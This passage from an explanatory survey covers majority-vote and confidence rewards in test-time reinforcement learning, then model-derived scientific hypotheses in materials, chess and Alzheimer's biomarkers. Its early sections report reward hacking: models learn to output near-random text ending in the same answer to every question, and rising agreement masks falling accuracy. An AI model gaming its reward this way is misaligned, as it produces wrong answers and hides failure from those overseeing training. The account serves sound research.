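10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

so the vote is less accurate than a single answer. Training on the vote then has these effects:

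| Right answers out of five | Probability | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | None, because all the rewards are equal |
| 3 or 4 | 31% | Makes the right answer more likely |
| 1 or 2 | 60% | Makes the wrong answer more likely |
| 0 | 8% | None, because all the rewards are equal |

The training pushes the model in the wrong direction about twice as often as in the right one. If this lowered the model's accuracy on this question to 30%, the next vote would be right only 16% of the time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular false answer earns rewards and so gains a larger share of the vote in each round.

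Taking more samples would make the majority vote on this question less accurate. Extra samples correct random errors, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that sampling more can't help when the model's most frequent answer is wrong. With 65 samples instead of five, the vote would be right about 5% of the time.

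Most maths problems have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can win a vote without a majority. If 40% of the model's answers were right and the other 60% were scattered over twenty different numbers, the right answer would win easily. Voting fails when the wrong answers concentrate on one number. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this can happen on complex problems, where the most common answer may reflect a systematic bias.

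If each question is considered separately, then, training could at best teach the model to give its original majority answer every time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 were right 66.4% of the time before training, so that should have been the limit for its single answers, but they reached 83.4%. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the accuracy of the majority answers also rose, to 85.2%. Many questions that began with a wrong majority answer must have ended with a right one, which their own votes can't explain.

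### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

The same kind of training can also make a model much worse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of maths problems and tested it on others. With two of the training sets, it did about as well at its peak as a model trained with gold labels. With the third, which had about 17,000 problems, it did about as well at first but peaked after 400–600 training steps and then got much worse, while the model trained with gold labels kept improving.

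The reward rose suddenly as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write essentially random words, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues explain that this is an ideal strategy for earning the reward, which depends only on whether the model's answers agree with each other.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, by Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), tested majority-vote rewards on Qwen and Llama models over long training runs. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths remained stable throughout, although the same model also made gains on science questions. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering "0" to unrelated questions about the mass of sugar in a solution and the top speed of a wheel. Its written reasoning had reached the correct result in both cases (68.4 grams for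 the sugar), but the solutions earned the full reward for ending in "0" because all the other sampled solutions did too.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, almost none of which it could solve, so nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. During training, the average share of answers that matched the majority climbed towards 100%, while the model's accuracy fell to zero.

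Successful training also raises agreement, so someone without the correct answers couldn't have told from agreement alone that this run had failed. Agreement is weaker evidence after such training because the training rewards agreement.

Training can also stall without collapsing. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, compared majority-vote rewards with gold labels for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster with majority-vote rewards, and accuracy levelled off when agreement peaked at around step 125. The model finished at 22% accuracy, against 63% for one trained with gold labels. The 63% is somewhat inflated, because that model had trained on the answers to the same questions it was tested on.

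### Why wrong votes can cancel

Wilson and colleagues think the questions in a batch should be considered together. Each question contributes an update, a list of small changes to the weights, and the training step adds these updates together. Because all the questions share the same weights, every update affects the answers to every question. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it.

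A wrong vote therefore does little harm to its own question. In the first batch of a training run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the researchers could analyse 76 questions with a wrong majority. They estimated that the combined update from the votes still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. The other questions in the batch helped these 76 almost exactly as much as they would have with gold labels. The question that the model gets right 40% of the time would normally be in a batch like this, where the other questions would usually outweigh the effect of its wrong vote.

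This works only if the wrong votes don't all push the model in the same direction. To measure whether they do, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes with the one that gold labels would have produced from the same answers:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) × (gold update) + misdirection

The number β is the shrinkage, the part of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. Misdirection is the part of the majority-vote update at right angles to the gold update. Suppose the gold update is (10, 0) and the majority-vote update is (8, 3). The shrinkage is 0.2, because the votes deliver only 8 of the 10 units, and the misdirection is (0, 3). Write R for the length of the misdirection divided by the length of the gold update, which is 0.3 here. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

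(1 − β) ÷ √((1 − β)² + R²) = 0.8 ÷ √(0.64 + 0.09) ≈ 0.94

A cosine of 1 means two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. If updates only shrank, the cosine would stay at 1 and the model would take smaller steps in the right direction, so misdirection is the more serious problem.

### How updates add up

Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how the lengths of the updates add up. If B updates each have length 1, and a is the average cosine between pairs of them, their sum has length

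√(B × (1 + (B − 1) × a))

| Updates added together | Length if a = 0 | Length if a = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,418 |

Updates with no common direction partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number, like the distance someone covers by taking each step in a random direction. If the updates share even a slight common direction, the sum eventually grows in proportion to their number. An average cosine of 0.02 between updates is hardly noticeable in any one pair, but it makes the sum of 10,000 updates 14 times as long as it would be with no common direction.

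Before training, the average cosine between gold updates in Qwen3-4B-Base was 0.022 for questions where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The average cosine between errors (the differences between the majority-vote and gold updates) was about 0.0004 and 0.0002, respectively, roughly the same as with random rewards. Because the errors had almost no common direction, the gold signal outgrows them in a large enough batch.

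For errors as large as the gold updates, the misdirection is given by

R² = w × (1 + (wB − 1) × e) ÷ (1 + (B − 1) × g)

where w is the share of questions with a wrong majority, and e and g are the average cosines between errors and between gold updates. Suppose 30% of the majorities are wrong and g is 0.02. If the errors have no common direction, R is about 0.22 in a batch of 256 and 0.04 in a batch of 10,000. If e is also 0.02, R is about 0.35 in the smaller batch, and no batch is large enough to bring it below 0.3.

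### Random flips and shared errors

A direct test is to flip some of the gold labels at random. If 30% are flipped, a right answer earns a reward of 1 only 70% of the time, and a wrong answer earns it 30% of the time. The expected difference in reward between right and wrong answers falls from 1 to 0.4. Because training depends on how each reward compares with the average for the question, the expected update points in the same direction but is only 40% as large.

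Wilson and colleagues compared flipping right/wrong labels at random with flipping them by a rule. The rule marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right, so every question pushed the model towards shorter answers. Mistakes like these, which push the model in the same direction and add up, are called shared errors. The table shows the cosine with the gold update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, corrected for the limited number of questions.

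| Labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

An estimated cosine can exceed 1, although the true value can't. In the bottom row, more than two-thirds of the labels were still right under the length rule, but the update pointed slightly away from the one that gold labels would give.

The correction is necessary because even two gold updates don't match if they come from different questions. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the researchers split the questions into two halves. The cosine between the two halves' gold updates was 0.606, and the cosine between a majority-vote update from one half and a gold update from the other was 0.600. The corrected cosine is

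X ÷ √(Y × Z)

where X compares majority votes with gold, Y compares gold with gold, and Z compares majority votes with majority votes, always across different halves. It came to 0.999 for this model and to between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models in the study. The uncertainty was larger for the Llama models, where a true value as low as about 0.93 would still fit the data.

Rahman and colleagues' tests give some support to this account. They replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer to the same question. Qwen models trained on maths and science kept most of their gains even when 70% of the labels were false, perhaps because the most common wrong answer is usually different for each question. Llama models, and a Qwen model trained on graph puzzles, got worse when 50% were false. However, Qwen models are known to improve even when rewards are unrelated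 to correctness, so their tolerance of false labels isn't strong evidence.

The account also explains how majority-vote training can improve the majority answer. Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 134 hard problems outside its training set. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of them at first, and after 20 steps of training it was right on 13 of those. Drawing new answers from an unchanged model would have corrected only about a third as many. The improvement must have come from training on other questions.

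### Where the result stops

Training can end in the wrong place even if each update is in the right direction. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from gold labels. But the accuracy of its majority answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% with gold labels. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently. Some of the early gain may also have come from better formatting. In the run with gold labels, the share of answers that a program could read rose from 67% to 84% within eight steps.

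Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain why gold labels stay ahead. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap, so misdirection at each step probably isn't the main cause. Errors from different steps seem to share a slight common direction. Over nine steps, they accumulated a little faster than errors in unrelated directions would, though still much more slowly than the gold signal.

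These training runs lasted only 26 steps and used one model, whereas the collapses on large sets of problems came after hundreds of steps. The same idea might explain them. An answer of "0" is rare at first and wins few votes, but once it wins on many questions, they all push the model towards it, so the errors are shared almost perfectly. This is a guess, because nobody in these studies measured the updates during a collapse.

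Training repeatedly on the same few questions is also risky, because the model can make the same mistakes each time, and those errors add up over many steps even if they cancel within one. The run that ended with zero accuracy went through its 30 problems 240 times. Repetition doesn't always cause collapse, though. Zuo and colleagues went through 30 problems from AIME 2024 80 times and still saw large gains. Their models could solve at least a few of the problems at the start, while the model that collapsed was right less than 1% of the time on its own set.

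Common misconceptions should be worse still. If a model had learned that heavier objects fall faster, its wrong votes on a hundred mechanics questions would all push it the same way, and adding more mechanics questions to the batch wouldn't help. Wilson and colleagues predict that majority votes will fail in such cases, but their experiments used maths problems and didn't test this. The prediction matters for scientific hypotheses, where a model's mistakes may well come from a few wrong ideas about the subject.

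### Rewarding confidence

A model can also reward itself for confidence, which doesn't require comparing a reply with its other answers as a majority vote does. One such measure, self-certainty, is how far the model's probabilities for each possible next word are from being equal, averaged over the whole reply. The reward is highest when the model is nearly certain of every word it writes.

In most of these experiments, confidence was a less reliable training signal than majority votes. Rahman and colleagues found that training on self-certainty eventually collapsed in every setting. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths, the pairing that had stayed stable with majority votes, collapsed after about 200 steps. Wang and colleagues tested a similar reward, called RENT, on five models and six sets of questions. Training collapsed before the end in 11 of the 30 combinations, compared with three for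 majority votes. RENT worked in some of the others, for example raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 6.1% to 16.7%, close to the 17.4% achieved with majority votes.

Wilson and colleagues' account may explain the difference. A majority vote differs from a gold label only on questions where the majority is wrong, and its mistakes vary from question to question. A confidence reward favours a confident manner on every question, including those the model gets right, so its errors have a common direction. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the corrected cosine for one reward based on self-certainty was 0.90, or 0.97 after adjustment for answer length. On two Llama models it was 0.76–0.79, even with that adjustment.

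A cosine of 0.97 leaves an error that doesn't shrink in larger batches, and training can repeat it at every step. A vote that favoured the model's most confident answers scored 0.975, so it didn't remove the problem. A separately trained reward model scored 0.98, so a reward from outside the model can have shared errors too.

### Remedies that use only the model's own votes

The simplest protection against collapse is to stop training at the peak. Shafayat and colleagues found that this preserved most of the gains, but locating the peak takes a small set of questions with gold labels. They also suggested two remedies that need no gold labels. One is to train only on easy questions, where most of the model's answers agree. The other is to collect the votes once, from the original model, and keep those pseudo-labels fixed. A model that starts answering "0" to everything is then rewarded only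 where "0" was already the majority answer. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model, though almost as accurate as fresh ones, delivered much less of the gold update.

In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) try to make better use of the votes in three ways. They count every answer as a possible pseudo-label and give more weight to the frequent ones, so that a correct minority answer isn't discarded. When the most common answer has very few votes, they treat all the answers as wrong. They also give less weight to questions on which the original model gave inconsistent answers. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on six tests, and on the four of them that cover maths.

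| Training | All six tests | Four maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 34.3% |
| Majority votes | 42.2% | 40.0% |
| Majority votes, easy questions only | 42.8% | 40.4% |
| Majority votes, fixed labels | 43.1% | 40.7% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| Gold labels | 51.4% | 49.0% |

RESTRAIN nearly matches training on gold labels across the six tests combined, but much of this comes from one science and technology test, where it scored 80.9% against 73.7% for gold labels. On maths, the subject the models had trained on, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between ordinary majority votes and gold labels. With another model, it closed just over half the gap on the six tests.

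Other methods are also more cautious about weak majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement on it is strong, and marks other answers as wrong to narrow the search. Wang and colleagues adjust the model less when the vote is close. They also save the model's solutions to a question once all the solutions agree, and train on these again if a later vote favours a different answer. On MATH-500, reusing the saved solutions raised a Llama model's final accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4%.

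*From the Inside Out* instead treats very high agreement as a warning. It reduces the influence of questions that get very few different answers, and weights the votes by confidence. The gains were modest. Qwen2.5-7B's average on three maths tests rose from 51.6% with ordinary votes to 53.3% with one version of the method. Training on the tests' own answers gave 78.7%.

One method relies on agreement among a model's answers and another penalises it, but both can be right at different times. Yu and colleagues found that before training, answers with more votes are more often correct. Later, the model's answers may agree because training has rewarded agreement. RESTRAIN therefore uses the original model to measure agreement on each question and never updates those measurements.

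The theory of shared errors suggests a different remedy, choosing the questions more carefully. Wilson and colleagues recommend using fresh, varied questions with pseudo-labels from the current model, so that the mistakes are less likely to align. But labels from the current model also allow a constant answer to take over, so this advice may suit short runs better than long ones.

The model's earlier training also matters. Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model on more mathematical text and then on worked solutions that spelled out the reasoning. After this, majority-vote training produced substantial gains, although it had failed on the standard version of the model. The worked solutions were essential, since training on final solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect.

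None of these remedies can identify a confident but wrong majority. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a reward becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. Running code to check an answer, or collecting a few human labels, would supply some of that evidence. Wang and colleagues accept that such a majority generally can't be detected without outside help, and they designed their method only to limit the damage from votes that more samples might have changed. When they tried it with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it collapsed, as ordinary majority voting had.

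## When do patterns inside a model turn out to be true of the world?

The maths problems used in majority-vote training came with answers, but to check a new pattern in a model of materials or human DNA, someone has to take measurements or wait for others to do so. Researchers have tested patterns from a model of scientific text, a chess program and a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood.

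### Materials close to the word "thermoelectric"

A thermoelectric material turns a difference in temperature into electricity. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) looked for new thermoelectric materials using only the text of scientific abstracts.

Researchers collected about 3.3 million abstracts, kept the 1.5 million that dealt with inorganic materials, and trained a small network called Word2vec on them. Word2vec learns to predict which words appear near a given word. It represents each word as a list of 200 numbers, called a word vector, and words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Chemical formulas count as words. The five formulas with vectors closest to that of LiCoO₂, which forms the positive electrode in many lithium-ion batteries, were all for materials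 with the same use, although nobody had programmed any chemistry into the network.

The word "thermoelectric" also has a vector, so the researchers could rank every material by how close its vector was to that one. Some materials ranked high even though no abstract mentioned them alongside "thermoelectric" or a related term. The researchers treated each of these high rankings as a prediction that the material was a thermoelectric.

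These predictions work rather like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease. The compound CsAgGa₂Se₄, for example, is strongly associated with the words "chalcogenide" and "band gap". Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides (compounds of sulphur, selenium or tellurium), and most have a band gap, an electronic property that metals lack. The vectors combine many such associations.

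The researchers first compared the predictions with physics calculations of the power factor, which is part of the standard measure of how well a thermoelectric works. The ten highest-ranked candidates had an average power factor of 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all 7,663 candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics.

However, these calculations are only a rough guide. For 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the calculated ranking had a correlation of just 0.31 with the measured power factors. The ranking from the word vectors, which used no physics, had a correlation of 0.59. But the measurements came from a review of thermoelectrics, so the abstracts probably already discussed many of these materials as thermoelectrics. The 0.59 is therefore good evidence that the vectors captured existing knowledge, but weaker evidence that they could predict new findings.

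### Predicting discoveries or predicting research

To test whether their method could predict later research, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained 18 sets of vectors, each on the abstracts published before a different year from 2001 to 2018, and checked whether later papers studied the top 50 predicted materials as thermoelectrics. Within five years, scientists were on average eight times as likely to have studied a predicted material as a random unstudied one, but only three times as likely as a random material with a band gap. A chemist could therefore have got a good part of the eightfold advantage by excluding metals.

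The best example is CuGaTe₂, which was among the top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009. Researchers reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and it was one of the best thermoelectrics known when Tshitoyan and colleagues were writing. Two others in that top five attracted interest eight or nine years after they would first have appeared in the predictions. Nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive elements.

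This test counts a prediction as successful if a paper mentions the material together with a thermoelectric keyword, whether or not the material works well. The vectors might therefore predict what scientists will study next, which is a claim about the world but not about the material.

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, found some support for this. They repeated the test with a method that records only which authors, materials and properties appear in the same papers. It treats a material as close to a property if chains of shared papers and co-authors often lead from one to the other. Its predictions for three properties, based on papers published before 2001, were on average about twice as precise as those from word vectors. Knowing who works on what evidently helps to predict which materials people will study. But that isn't the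 whole explanation, because the method still beat the word vectors when it almost ignored the authors.

Their predictions for COVID-19 show the same problem more clearly. Within a year, 36–38% of the drugs their two methods picked were in clinical trials, compared with 10% of those picked from text alone. But drugs enter trials because experts think they are worth testing, and many then fail.

Scientists often have good reasons for what they study, so being studied is still some evidence in a material's favour. Tshitoyan and colleagues searched by hand for earlier work on the first 150 predictions they made from the full set of abstracts. Papers outside their collection had already studied 48 of these materials as thermoelectrics. This is encouraging because the model predicted them without those papers, but it also means that about a third of the hypotheses were not new to science.

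### Later tests of the same idea

The review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) treats the 2019 work as the defining demonstration of this approach. It also notes that Word2vec gives each word a single vector, whatever the context. Newer language models compute a different activation for a word in each sentence. In *From Tokens to Materials*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2024) averaged such activations over up to 100 sentences about each material and used the averages to rank almost the same set of measured thermoelectrics. Their ranking correlated at 0.59 with the overall measure of performance, compared with 0.52 for the 2019 vectors. However, the sentences came from papers published up to 2023, and some may have reported the measurements that the ranking was supposed to predict.

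Testing against laboratory measurements of many closely related materials avoids some of these difficulties. Zhang and Stricker (2026), in *From Word2Vec to Transformers*, used word vectors to choose among electrocatalysts, materials that speed up reactions such as splitting water. They represented each mixture of elements by a weighted average of the elements' vectors, so an alloy that is half silver and half palladium gets the average of the vectors for "Ag" and "Pd". They then kept the mixtures with the most extreme combinations of closeness to "conductivity" and to "dielectric", and compared the best of these with the best in the whole collection. The table shows four of the collections.

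| Elements in the mixtures | Mixtures measured | Mixtures kept | Shortfall of the best one kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver, palladium, ruthenium | 342 | 14 | 0% |
| Silver, gold, palladium, platinum, rhodium | 327 | 9 | 3.8% |
| Silver, palladium, platinum | 341 | 15 | 23.4% |
| Nickel, palladium, platinum, ruthenium | 4,026 | 391 | 0% |

Choosing 14 of the 342 mixtures at random would include the best one only about 4% of the time, so the success in the top row is unlikely to be luck alone. Getting close to the best is easier if many mixtures perform similarly. The method failed badly with a newer text model on the nickel collection, where it kept 465 mixtures and the best of them fell 80.9% short. A researcher could not have predicted from the vectors alone which collection or model would give poor results.

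### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

The word vectors came from text that people had written, so each prediction combined information that people had already recorded. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and may have found ideas that no person has had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such ideas and teach them to grandmasters.

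Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations for positions in the continuation it preferred with those for positions in worse ones, and searched for a direction that separated the two. For example, the preferred continuation might pass through two positions with activations (2, 5) and (3, 6), and a worse one through (2, 1) and (4, 2). The direction (0, 1) separates them because the second number is higher in the preferred continuation at both steps, while the first number doesn't distinguish them consistently. The search favours directions with as many zeros as possible, because they pick out fewer things at once.

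The arrow is a concept vector, and it comes without a name. To find out what it represents, the researchers collected prototypes, the positions that lie furthest along it. Many of the vectors were of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet play the prototypes well, trained it on some of them, and tested it on others. If it learned to choose the final version's moves, the prototypes had something in common that another player could learn.
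- **Novelty.** They worked out which directions best account for AlphaZero's activations on games between people, and which do so for its own games. They kept a concept if the directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better.

Neither filter tests whether the idea is good chess. The earlier version of AlphaZero has the same design as the final version and learned from the same kind of games, so it could probably learn bad habits from the final version as well as good ideas. The novelty filter compares recorded games, and a grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely comes up in them.

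The four grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of prototype positions. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those positions, without any explanation in words. When they attempted new positions illustrating the same concepts, all four did better than on the first set.

The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it measured whether people could learn to choose as AlphaZero does. Its results don't show that the moves were best. The reason to trust the moves is AlphaZero's superhuman record, an independent test based on play against opponents under the rules of chess. Even so, a very strong player can have weak habits. The study also had only four participants, too few to show how reliably the teaching works, and they might have improved on the second set of puzzles just by noticing that the researchers liked surprising moves.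 A stricter study would give some players ordinary puzzles for comparison and have another program evaluate everyone's moves.

A chess idea may also hold only for familiar kinds of position. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The network's play dropped towards amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. As Lomasov and colleagues point out, the AlphaZero study used only standard chess. AlphaZero might cope better than their network did, but its concepts would need testing in Chess960 before anyone called them general truths about chess.

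*Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the AlphaZero work pioneering and notes that little research has used the knowledge in superhuman chess programs to teach people.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Pleiades is a model with 7 billion weights that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA, including the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Its training data also recorded methylation, the presence of small chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on the model's activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with it.

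Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, wanted to know what the classifier relied on. Its paper *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes two ways of finding out. Linear probes accurately predicted both methylation and fragment length from the activations, but probe accuracy alone doesn't show whether the classifier used either of them.

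The other method was a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. In the earlier two-number example, it might rebuild the toast activation, (3, 1), from one unit of the bread direction, (2, −1), and one unit of another direction, (1, 2), leaving other features at zero. Unlike the autoencoders that describe activations in words, a sparse autoencoder outputs only numbers, so somebody has to work out what each feature responds to.

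Goodfire estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis and found that nine accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, and Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most.

The exact count of nine probably doesn't mean much. Hu and colleagues explain that activations can be broken into sparse features in more than one way, and that autoencoders trained separately on the same model can produce different features. But those features may still cover the same region of the activation space, so the link to fragment length is more likely to hold up than the count.

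Goodfire turned this claim about the classifier into a claim about patients, that fragment lengths in the blood differ between people with and without Alzheimer's. To test this, the researchers built a much simpler classifier that didn't use Pleiades's activations. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measures. They resampled the training group 100 times and kept the 11 measures that were useful in at least 90 of the samples.

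They then tried the classifier on 25 people from a separate study, who differed from the training group mainly in age, diagnostic method and sample handling.

### What an AUROC of 0.78 means

Goodfire scored each classifier by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same kind of ranking score used for the truth probes. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen person with Alzheimer's scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing would again get 0.5. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's and 13 didn't, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs to compare, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the classifier ranked about 122 of them correctly.

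The share of people who would get a correct diagnosis depends on the score at which a doctor calls the result positive, so an AUROC doesn't give that share.

| Information in the simple classifier | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are very wide because there were so few people. Fragment length could be barely better than guessing or close to perfect. The results also don't firmly establish that it is better than methylation, since the two intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. They support only the claim that fragment length probably carries some information about who has an Alzheimer's diagnosis, which is enough to justify a larger study. Goodfire said validation in larger groups was under way.

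A larger study might confirm the association without explaining it. Goodfire warns that fragment length might track the disease itself or a confounder, something else that differs between patients and healthy volunteers. If clinics tended to store patients' blood for longer than volunteers' blood, and the DNA broke down in storage, short fragments would predict a diagnosis without having anything to do with the brain. Testing on a second group of people helps guard against this, unless both studies handled their samples in the same way.

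Goodfire also tried the classifier on data from a Parkinson's disease study, where its AUROC was 0.51. If short fragments were a sign of any degenerative brain disease, we might expect a higher score. But the classifier might have failed because the laboratory work was different, so this is limited evidence that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's.

The model helped researchers choose where to look. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths for early detection, and a scientist could have tried them for Alzheimer's without Pleiades. Goodfire says their systematic use for Alzheimer's was unexplored, and describes its contribution as helping to decide which of many possible signals to test first.

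### Predicting orbits without gravity

Goodfire could test its claim about fragment length without knowing why the lengths differed. A claim about the mechanism behind a pattern is harder to get from a model, because a model can predict well without representing the mechanism.

Planets are a clear example. Kepler described their orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity. For a planet in a circular orbit around a star at the point (0, 0), moving through the same angle θ at every time step, there is an even simpler rule:

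next position = 2 cos θ × (current position) − (previous position)

If θ is 60°, 2 cos θ is 1, so the next position is the current one minus the previous one. A planet that moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.87) will next be at (−0.5, 0.87). The rule is exact for this orbit, but it doesn't include mass or force, and it wouldn't help predict what would happen if the star became twice as heavy.

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but probing them consistently failed to reveal Newtonian mechanics. Even a perfect readout of the rules these models had learned would not have led anyone to the law of gravity.

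Models of biology have given mixed results. Posner and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on protein models recover features for known structures, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. These patterns are real, but researchers could recognise them because biologists had already described them. In Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity, the internal connections reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control which. Such models also did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effect of altering a gene.

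If genes A and B are usually active together because a third gene switches both on, a model can use A to predict B, but a drug that blocks A will leave B unchanged. An experiment that blocks A would expose the mistaken belief that A switches on B, while more observations of untreated cells might only strengthen that belief.

Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability describes the model, not the world, and that better tools for reading models won't reveal a mechanism the models never learned. They propose training models from the start to build their predictions out of reusable mechanisms. Their argument seems right if the goal is to read a law of nature directly out of a network. It is weaker against using networks as a source of leads, since a lead can be worth following even if the model found it by a shortcut. For example, CuGaTe₂ is a good thermoelectric, even though Word2vec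 represents nothing about how heat or electricity moves through it.

### Who did the reading

None of these models put its own pattern into words. Word2vec can only predict neighbouring words, so Tshitoyan and colleagues chose "thermoelectric" and decided to count closeness to it as a prediction. Schut and colleagues wrote the program that searched AlphaZero's activations, and the grandmasters had to interpret the positions themselves. Goodfire needed a second network to separate Pleiades's features, and people had to notice that the features tracked fragment length and turn that into something they could measure in blood.

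A language model trained on the same data might be able to do more of this itself, perhaps with a translator that turns its activations into text. It could then write "people with Alzheimer's have shorter DNA fragments in their blood" even if nobody had thought to ask about fragments. This would save the researchers some work finding the hypothesis, but they would still need to test blood from many more than 25 people to find out whether it was true.

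## What outside checks keep false conjectures from being accepted?

Testing a claim about Alzheimer's disease on hundreds of patients takes months, so a program that proposes thousands of hypotheses needs a faster way to discard most of them. The earliest such programs scored their own hypotheses, and a person reviewed the results.

### AM and its scores for interest

Douglas Lenat wrote one of these programs, AM, at Stanford University in the 1970s to invent mathematical concepts. It started with 115 ideas from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb (Lenat, *AM*, 1976). It had no concept of number and could not prove anything.

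AM was not a neural network, so it had no hidden representations to read. Each concept's definition was a short LISP program, and AM made new concepts by altering these programs. In *EURISKO*, Lenat gives the example of "set of sets", whose definition checks that something is a set and that each of its members is also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in both places defines a list of lists. AM then looked for examples of the new concept and for patterns among them.

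Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, describes several of the steps that took AM from lists to prime numbers and beyond:

1. AM had a test for whether two lists were equal, which very few pairs passed. It loosened the test to "has the same length".
2. It turned every item in a list into the same symbol, T, so that any two lists of three items became identical. Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers".
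3. Operations on the rows gave AM addition and multiplication. By running multiplication backwards, it could find a number's factors.
4. Some numbers turned out to have just two factors, and AM made these a concept of their own, the primes.
5. It tried adding only primes together, looked at the results, and proposed that every even number is a sum of primes.

The last of these is essentially Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and was still unproved when AM arrived at it. AM's only evidence for it was the examples it had tried.

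AM then gave each concept a score for how interesting it was. It discarded the dull ones, kept mildly interesting ones as notes on an existing concept, and gave very interesting ones a full entry, which it could then alter. Many worthless concepts still got through, such as an operation that checked whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, "true" or "false", into a set. AM also favoured anything its user had recently mentioned, so a user could steer the search just by showing an interest.

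### Why the method worked on mathematics

AM's results impressed people, but it was hard to tell what had produced them. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a paper also called *AM*, used the program as an example of AI research that relies on impressive programs without a clearly stated theory. In the version that Partridge (1990) reprinted, they warn that a written theory may not match the program that is supposed to support it. AM's published rules contained undefined phrases such as "structurally similar", so its discoveries might have depended on code that Lenat had never described.

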